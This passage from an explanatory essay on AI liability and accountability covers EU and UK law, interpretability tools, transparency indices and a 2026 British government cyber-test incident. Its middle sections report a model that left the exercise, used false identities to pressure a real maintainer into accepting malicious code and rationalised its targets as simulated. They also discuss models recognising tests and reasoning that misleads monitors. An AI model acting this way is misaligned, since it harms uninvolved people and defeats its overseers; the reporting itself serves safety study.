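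In an EU country, the benefit applicant could rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, because the Act classes software that assesses eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. She would be entitled to hear how the agency used her score of 74, though probably not how the network calculated it. The Act does not give her a claim for compensation.

These articles would do little directly for the victims of a car crash. The Act leaves cars mainly to the EU's vehicle-safety rules, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those rules. Article 86 does not cover driving systems.

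The Act can strengthen a claim under the Product Liability Directive for systems it does cover. If a product lacks logs that the law requires, that breach can itself lead a court to presume a defect, so a manufacturer can't improve its position in court by recording nothing.

Articles 12 and 13 were due to apply from August 2026 to systems such as benefit software. In 2026, the EU agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before the end of 2027.

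### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims of carelessness. While the Product Liability Directive covers manufacturers and others who supply products, the AI Liability Directive would also have helped people sue organisations that use AI. It would have applied to any harm that national law recognises, potentially including discrimination.

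It used similar legal tools. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect the member states and the European Parliament to agree on it. Many companies and some governments thought the AI Act and the new product rules were enough, and the Commission was under pressure to reduce regulation. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, opposed the withdrawal. People who suffer financial loss or discrimination now depend on national law, which varies by country and often requires them to prove carelessness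 without the help of a presumption.

### The Florida crash under European rules

Suppose Tesla sold the same car, with the same software and advertising, in Germany in 2027, and McGee had the same accident there. A claim might go as follows.

1. Angulo and Benavides's family would probably turn first to the car's insurer. German law makes the keeper of a car liable for injuries it causes without proof of carelessness, up to a limit. They could also sue Tesla under the Product Liability Directive.

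2. They would need enough facts to make the claim plausible. The police report and McGee's statement that he had been using driver assistance would probably be sufficient. The court could then order Tesla to disclose the snapshot and the record of McGee's lockouts.

3. Tesla might reply, as it did in Florida, that it had no snapshot. If the court later learned that the file had been on Tesla's servers all along, it could presume that the car was defective. In Florida, Bloom would not treat the defect as proven because she found no bad faith. The directive's presumption refers only to a failure to disclose, so a careless search could be enough. Tesla would answer that the claimants had recovered the file before the trial and no longer needed the presumption.

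4. With the file available, the court would ask whether the car was as safe as people are entitled to expect. It would consider how Tesla presented the car and how drivers could foreseeably misuse it, including through lack of concentration. The manual would help Tesla, while the commercial and the 23 lockouts would help the claimants. They could also call the failure to brake an obvious malfunction, but Tesla would reply that it had designed the brakes for vehicles ahead in the same lane.

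5. The claimants would then have to connect the defect to the crash. If they couldn't tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes, the court could presume the connection, provided that it was likely. This presumption would be much less useful for the claim that better monitoring would have kept McGee's eyes on the road. That is a question about a driver's behaviour, and no amount of access to the software would settle it.

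6. Tesla could try to rebut any presumption with tests of the car. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the car. This defence depends on the state of scientific knowledge, so showing that other carmakers had designed their cars in the same way would not be enough. The earlier warnings from accident investigators would make it difficult.

7. If Tesla lost, it would owe the victims full compensation, and could try to recover part of it from McGee. Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured person because a third party was also at fault. On the Florida jury's figures, that would be $129 million instead of $42.6 million. But the directive provides for no punitive damages, and European courts usually award far less for pain and suffering, so the final sum would almost certainly be much smaller than $243 million.

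European technology and manufacturing associations objected to these rules while the EU was negotiating them. They argued that the presumptions come close to reversing the burden of proof, that disclosure orders could expose trade secrets, and that insurance would become more expensive. The effect of the presumptions depends largely on how strictly national courts interpret "excessive" difficulty and a "likely" defect. If courts consider almost any neural network too complex, a manufacturer could lose cases in which its product worked properly, because it is hard to prove that a network did not malfunction.

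BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, by contrast, wanted manufacturers to bear the burden of proof from the start, because under the directive claimants would still have to pay lawyers and experts to persuade a court that a presumption applied. It also opposed the defence for undiscoverable defects. BEUC's approach would be simpler for victims but would require manufacturers to defend themselves against weak claims that the directive lets courts reject early.

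### Britain names the company in advance

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires a company to accept responsibility for how a car drives before the government authorises the car to drive itself without a person monitoring it. This company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, may be the carmaker or the software developer. It must show that it has the money and competence to meet its obligations.

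While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. If it runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. The person must still take over when the car asks them to and gives them enough time. An older law, from 2018, makes the insurer compensate anyone injured by a self-driving car, and the insurer can then pursue the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to analyse the software or decide which company to sue.

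Naming a company in advance largely avoids the responsibility gap, the worry that nobody can fairly answer for a machine that learns. This works because the government can keep the car off the road until a company accepts the role. Such a requirement would be harder to enforce for software that anyone can download.

The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes, not to establish blame or liability. Air-accident investigators work in much the same way, on the theory that people speak more openly when the investigation is not meant to punish them. Companies must share safety information with the regulator, and withholding it or giving false information is an offence.

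The Act would not have protected McGee. Autopilot required him to supervise it, so the government could not have authorised it as self-driving, and he would have remained legally responsible as the driver. The Act's advertising rules are more relevant to his case, because they make it an offence to market a vehicle not authorised as self-driving in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can safely drive itself without supervision. A prosecutor could bring a case before any crash, using only the advertisement and the list of authorised vehicles. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

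## General-purpose AI models: inspecting the network and answering for its acts

Britain can keep a self-driving car off the road until a company agrees to take responsibility for it, because the car does one job in public. A large language model does many jobs for people its developer has never met. It may draft refusal letters for a benefit office and also look for security flaws in a bank's software. Many of these models also work as agents, pursuing long tasks by running programs and using the internet with little supervision.

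In July 2026, an agent in a British government test acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. The investigators could read what it had written at each step and replay the episode hundreds of times. They learned a good deal about its behaviour but could only hypothesise about how training had produced that behaviour.

### Documents, weights and internal activity

Most people can inspect a language model only through documents. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report on how they tested the model and what they found. Readers depend on the developer's choice of tests and can seldom repeat the tests under the same conditions.

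Some developers also let anyone download a model's weights. Outsiders can then run the model privately, change it and record every step of its arithmetic. But Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, point out that studying or modifying a system freely requires its documentation and training data as well as its code and weights. With the weights alone, a researcher might show that a model treats two groups differently, but not which training texts caused this. Many models advertised as open come without the training code or data, a practice that critics call open-washing.

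Interpretability researchers go further and try to interpret a model's internal activity. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The researchers want to know what those numbers represent.

One tool for inspecting a network is the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe and improve in *Circuits Updates*. It estimates how much a small change in each activation would alter what the network computes later. Averaging these estimates over many positions in many texts gives a fixed table for each layer, which researchers can use to turn that layer's activations into scores for words. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values 3 and 1, and the table gave them weights of 2 and 0 for "Japan" and 0 and 4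 for "Korea". "Japan" would score 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 and "Korea" 3 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4, so the lens would list "Japan" first.

A model asked for the capital of the country where Kyoto lies can answer "Tokyo" without ever writing "Japan". If the lens shows "Japan" in the middle layers, the researcher has probably found an unwritten step. The original lens gave every position equal weight, so some very noisy positions distorted the average. The improved version sorts activations into groups and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that it detected intermediate steps more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

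Such tools matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now runs monitors that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

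A complete account of a network's mechanisms has proved much harder to obtain. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from full reverse-engineering to more practical problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Without a complete account, researchers can look for signs of deception in a particular run, but they can't certify that a model will never deceive anyone. Reading a network's activations shows only that a concept was present. To find out whether the concept caused an action, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

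If a model's weights are secret, only the developer and the people it gives access to can do any of this. Eric Loomis faced the same lack of access with COMPAS, but in this case even the developer doesn't fully understand how the model works.

### What the Transparency Index counts

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators such as whether the developer discloses the size of its model. The average score was 37. Meta scored highest with 54 and Amazon lowest with 12.

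The table sorts the 2023 indicators by subject.

| Subject | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer built the model | 32 | Sources of training data, wages of data workers, energy use |
| What the model is, how it runs and who can get access to it | 11 | Size, architecture, access to the weights |
| What it can do, and how it performs in tests of risks and safeguards | 22 | Tests for unintentional harm |
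| Release, rules of use, user data and documentation | 28 | Terms of service, appeals against enforcement |
| Use and impact | 7 | Affected sectors and countries, redress for harm |

Of the 100 indicators, 43 cover a model's origins and workings. The 22 on abilities and tests mostly concern behaviour in a laboratory, and only seven indicators cover a model's use and impact in the world. No indicator covers who would be liable for harm, but three come close to answerability. They cover whether users get reasons when the developer enforces its rules against them, whether they can appeal, and whether people can seek redress for harm.

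Companies scored lowest on use and impact, averaging 11%. No developer disclosed which sectors, people or countries its model affected, and none offered users a way to seek redress. The 2023 paper warned that transparency is not the same as responsibility. Under its scoring, for example, a company earns a point for disclosing what it pays data workers even if the pay is terrible.

The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 40 in 2025, the latest edition. Smith and colleagues cite the 17-point fall as evidence that companies have not become more open. That may be slightly too harsh, because the 2025 edition used revised indicators and included new companies. But companies still disclose especially little about training data, and many don't disclose a model's size.

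### The July 2026 test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tests new models for dangerous abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each model had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. In ten of the runs, a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

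In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. Reviewers became suspicious and rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the last day, general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been monitoring the exercise with tools designed to detect a model leaving it.

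AISI and Anthropic then investigated separately and published their findings on 23 October. They shared the transcripts under an agreement that let a few researchers on each side read them without redactions. AISI therefore saw far more than the public usually does, including the model's full written reasoning (the text it produced for itself before each action), but it didn't have the details of how Anthropic had trained the model.

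### What the replays showed

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the simulation. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They used the summaries that software makes when a long task produces more text than a model can take in at once.

1. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated.
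2. They added between 0 and 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model carry on from the edited summary, while a simulator without internet access supplied realistic responses.
4. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was allowed.

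With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but its behaviour hardly changed. With all 16 statements, it still attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still went ahead in three of 25 runs.

A false belief about the maintainer is therefore not enough to explain the behaviour. The result also shows the limits of questioning a model about its own conduct, because correct answers in an interview did not predict correct behaviour during the task. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear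 gap.

The researchers also studied the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 that were plainly invalid. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date being 2026, although the model had come into use in June 2026. In 90% of its answers, it cited the presence of a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. Every invalid reason favoured the conclusion that the target was legitimate, a pattern the researchers call "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 showed it more often than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

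To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the team built 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer, and two never did. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, its reasoning included a correct statement that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

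### What remained unexplained

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let the model continue. They call their evidence indirect. Testing the idea properly would require comparing versions of the model from different stages of training, or training new ones with different rewards. Only Anthropic, or researchers it gives access to, could do that with Mythos 5.

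The two organisations also differ on why Anthropic's newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models had recognised the test. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

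Much of AISI's evidence comes from the model's written reasoning, which may not faithfully record what drove its actions and can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic investigated a separate set of incidents and concluded that its own monitoring would probably have missed one of them, because the model's reasoning made a harmful action look legitimate. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey gives as a reason for reading activations directly.

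### What AISI and Anthropic said of their own part

AISI acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It had given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI had also not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not previously been clear that well-trained models needed to be told. It admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

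AISI added that faulty instructions did not fully explain the behaviour, because models had also gone out of bounds in runs with sound instructions. It has since tightened its control of internet access and begun monitoring tests while they run.

In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic addressed its own model's conduct, which it called "a severe form of dishonesty". It also noted that internet access was on and the filters it supplies with general-release models were off.

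These accounts are compatible, since AISI chose the conditions and Anthropic made the model that behaved this way in them. AISI's admission that its judgment was outdated is the clearest statement about blame in any of these documents, and it did not depend on interpretability. As with the benefit agency that bought software it could not inspect, the important facts are what the organisation knew and what it decided to risk. For Anthropic, the equivalent question is what its own tests had shown about Mythos 5 before AISI received it without filters.

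Neither organisation has had to pay anyone. If the maintainer had accepted the code and users of the project had lost data, those users might have sued both organisations. The Record noted that incidents like this one had raised questions about liability and standards of disclosure. The replays show that the behaviour was repeatable, which would help these users argue that the developer could have foreseen it, but they do not show how a court should divide the loss.

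### What an outside reviewer could judge

Both organisations have asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to review the incidents further. METR had already examined Anthropic's broader safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger. Misalignment here means a tendency to act against the developer's intentions. The public version omits some material.

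In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's argument on behalf of METR, using Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

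Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could have reached the same conclusion as the reviewers about the overall risk while trusting the monitoring too much.

The reviewers saw only the internal report, not the data behind it. Anthropic could also have vetoed or cut their review, although it made no cuts and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Meta's study of its feeds had a similar weakness.

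METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second and deeper review in November, drew on extensive private data from Anthropic about how much its models were speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. This time Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could reveal whether the company had redacted anything and whether the redacted information was important to METR's findings. These terms make a review more credible, but they don't allow METR to order a change or impose a penalty.

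### Incident reports that the law requires

California and the European Union now require some developers to report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The EU's rules for general-purpose models, part of the AI Act, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act |
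|---|---|---|
| Models covered by the reporting duty | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Incidents | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
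| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The July incident probably falls outside both lists, because it caused no known injury or serious damage and the model deceived a software maintainer rather than its developer. If so, the public learned of it because AISI chose to publish. Even an incident that must be reported in California might stay private, because the state exempts these reports from its public-records law.

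Both laws make the developer answerable to the authorities. The EU also requires a developer based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the Union before offering a model there, with an exception for some open-source models. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for breaking it, so a voluntary promise becomes a duty once the company includes it in the framework. Neither law gives an injured person a new right to compensation.

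### Developer, deployer and user

If the benefit office uses a general-purpose model to draft its letters, then under the AI Act the company that trained the model is its provider, and the office is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The provider has to document the model for companies that build products on it. The office decides what the system may do, who checks the letters and when to stop using it. A clerk who types in a request is the user in the everyday sense, but the office has the deployer's legal duties.

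If a letter states a rule that doesn't exist, the applicant will usually turn first to the office that sent it. Holding an organisation responsible for such an error can require little inspection of the system that made it. In a 2024 Canadian case, a chatbot on Air Canada's website had misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Without needing to know how the chatbot worked, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its site and ordered it to compensate him.

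Claims against the developer are harder. The applicant's loss is purely financial, so the EU's new Product Liability Directive does not cover it. The developer can also argue that the office gave the model bad instructions or ignored the model's documentation. That argument weakens if many customers with different instructions see the same fault, so records from several deployers may reveal more about the developer's part than records from one. A deployer that retrains a model extensively can take on a provider's duties.

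Individual users are responsible for what they deliberately ask a model to do, such as writing a fraudulent invoice. Responsibility is less clear when an agent does something its user didn't ask for. For example, a man might ask an agent to get a refund from a shop, and the agent might try to break into the shop's accounts. The company that offers the agent may not have known about this, and the developer may have trained the model to refuse such actions.

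Another Californian law, AB 316, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so none of the three can defend a claim by arguing that it acted autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault. To assess those arguments, a court would want to see the man's request, the permissions the company had given the agent and any earlier reports of similar behaviour. The model's activations might show whether it had represented the accounts as belonging to someone else, but the court would still have to decide who should have stopped the agent.
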